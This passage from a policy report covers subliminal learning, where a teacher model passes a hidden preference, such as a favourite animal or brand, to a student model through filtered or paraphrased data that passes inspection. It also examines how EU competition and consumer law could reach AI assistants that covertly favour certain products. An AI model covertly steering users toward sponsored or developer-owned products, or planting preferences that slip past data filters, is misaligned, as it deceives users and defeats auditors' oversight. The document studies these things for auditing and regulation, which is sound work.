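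Filtering the data doesn't reliably prevent a teacher model from passing a preference to its student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used eight new kinds of training task and removed references to the teacher's favourite animal, first with fixed rules and then with GPT-4.1 as a judge. The student still picked up the preference in all eight.

Ordinary prose can also carry a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. An auditor reading the contradictory text might conclude that it would make the model like the animal less.

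These experiments did not use brands, but Talaei and colleagues planted one of their Fanta preferences without using the word "Fanta". The student's preference also may not match the teacher's exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's number sequences often strengthens related traits as well. If this holds for brands, a teacher that favours one orange drink might produce a student that favours another.

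*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect in Qwen and, more weakly, in Gemma, but reports essentially none in Ministral. Most evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same model, and results are mixed when they are built on different ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the limited form of fine-tuning described earlier. If that is right, the effect should be less of a concern for developers who retrain all of a model's weights. The effect has also appeared in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method.

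Someone could deliberately use subliminal learning to hide a preference in data that passes inspection, but an innocent developer could also unknowingly inherit a preference from a teacher model. An auditor should therefore ask which models generated the training data and test them for the same preference. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracing the data's origins and testing the model that produced it may still work when filtering fails.

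### Laws that do not depend on intent

Calling a tilt a secret loyalty, as defined in the first section, requires showing that someone intended it. A regulator that only wants the tilt corrected may not need to show intent. Three sets of European Union (EU) rules illustrate the alternatives.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What a regulator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of dominance, as in the Google Shopping case | Companies that dominate a market | Discriminatory conduct that restricts competition |
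| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Designated "gatekeepers" | Better ranking for the company's own products than for similar ones |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business dealing with consumers | Undisclosed payment for a higher ranking |

The Google Shopping case was decided on Google's conduct and its effect on competition. The European Commission began the case in 2010, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*. In 2017, the Commission found that Google had placed its own comparison-shopping results first, in boxes with pictures and text, while showing rivals' results as plain blue links. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) dismissed Google's final appeal but did not make self-preferencing unlawful in general. According to Mondaq, the court ruled against Google because the company had discriminated against its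 rivals and had not competed "on the merits".

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) removes much of that work. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own products "more favourably" than other companies' similar products, and Article 8(1) requires the gatekeeper to demonstrate that it complies. According to recital 11, the law pursues its aims independently of any effect on competition in a particular market.

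The European Commission applied the ban in its 2026 Google decision. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) attributes €460 million of the total to self-preferencing in search. PPC Land reports that the Commission asked whether Google offered a distinct service alongside its search results, whether other companies offered similar services, and whether Google gave its own more prominence. The Commission declined to investigate harm, and what Google knew mattered only for the fine, which required at least negligence.

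In its decision, the Commission treated both how often a service appears and how much information accompanies it as forms of prominence. On that reading, an AI assistant could breach the ban by describing its developer's products at greater length, as the models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did with sponsored books. The Commission also held that a gatekeeper treats companies unequally if it requires them, without justification, to become its business partners to get equal prominence. So a developer could not easily defend favouring its partners' products by saying that only partners may supply product data.

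But Article 6(5) protects rivals of the gatekeeper's own products. If a gatekeeper took money to favour an outside company's vacuum cleaners, the ban would probably not apply, and the rules on paid ranking would matter more. The Digital Markets Act leaves the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in force (recital 12). Under that directive, providing search results without clearly disclosing payment for a higher ranking has been unfair in all circumstances since May 2022. Its Article 11 allows courts or authorities to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss.

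This rule applies only when there was a payment, so it doesn't cover emergent tilts, and somebody still has to find the payment. If a supplier had planted the tilt without the assistant provider's knowledge, the provider's accounts would have no record of a payment.

### Do these rules reach AI assistants?

The law on abuse of dominance applies to an AI company only if it dominates a market. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold, so it covers companies that offer assistants to European consumers. A chatbot's answer may not count as "search results" under the directive's specific ban, but the general rules against hiding commercial intent don't depend on that phrase.

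The Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, and its definition of ranking includes cases where an assistant presents only one result. Article 6(5) applies to a company's assistant only once the Commission has designated it. The Commission had designated none by May 2026, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site summarising Tech Policy Press coverage. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot could be designated as a virtual assistant. The law firm Hausfeld argues in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that the definition could include ChatGPT or Claude, because it covers software that answers questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services". ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, stresses in a white paper that a standalone AI service falls outside the law unless it fits an existing category.

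Google's position differs because Google Search is already designated. The July decision does not cover the search engine's AI features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the Commission says it is still discussing how Google will apply the decision's principles to them.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, making it the first chatbot with that status. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to commission a yearly outside audit, give approved researchers access to data and keep a public archive of advertisements, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Although the law doesn't ban self-preferencing, it requires the company to assess risks to fundamental rights, including consumer protection, so an auditor might be able to examine hidden commercial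 leanings under that heading. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function. It is less clear whether an auditor could also examine answers that come from the model's weights alone.

### Should a measured leaning be enough?

Under an effect-based duty, a developer would have to correct or justify a measured leaning whatever its origin. The main argument for this duty is that buyers and rival companies lose as much from an accidental leaning as from a planted one of equal size. The developer also holds most of the evidence of intent and is best placed to run tests with clean checkpoints. A rule that punished only deliberate planting would reward developers for never checking, since a company that runs no tests can truthfully say it knew of no leaning.

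The main objection is that such a duty could penalise honest judgments of quality. In the earlier example with hidden reliability data, the assistant rewarded durability and favoured no brand, yet it showed an unexplained 4-point lead for brand A. It would break a law that set a 3-point limit, and the developer could comply by making it recommend brand A less often. If brand A's machines were 8 points more likely to last five years, then for every 100 buyers who switched to a rival, eight more would have a broken machine within five years.

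Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, makes a related complaint about the Digital Markets Act in Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*. He says that compliance forces the company to remove features people like, such as instant hotel prices. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Commission's method could allow this problem. It decides whether two services are similar by what they do, so a better service and a worse one can count as similar.

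Haupt proposes a way for companies to prove that quality explains their rankings. The company would randomise the ranking for a small share of users, perhaps 0.01%, and use the results to estimate how well each product does in each position. It would then have to show that who owns a product has no effect on its normal ranking beyond what those estimates account for. Haupt intends the test to also cover AI agents that shop for their users.

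The proposal doesn't require investigating motives, but it depends on choosing a good measure of success. Haupt suggests clicks or purchases, which an assistant can increase by praising a mediocre product. Returns would be a better measure, but they would need a larger experiment. A sample of 0.01% of 100 million shopping answers would contain 10,000 answers and, at one purchase for every 50 answers, produce only 200 purchases. The comparison of return rates in the previous section needed about 1,210 purchases in each group.

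A more cautious law could require developers to explain a measured tilt, and fine only those who knew or should have known about a tilt they could not justify. It could also cover only tilts toward products that earn the developer money, where a motive for favouritism is most likely. Developers would then not have to defend every preference their models pick up from the web. But this limit would exclude a preference that an outsider had planted for a company with no connection to the developer.
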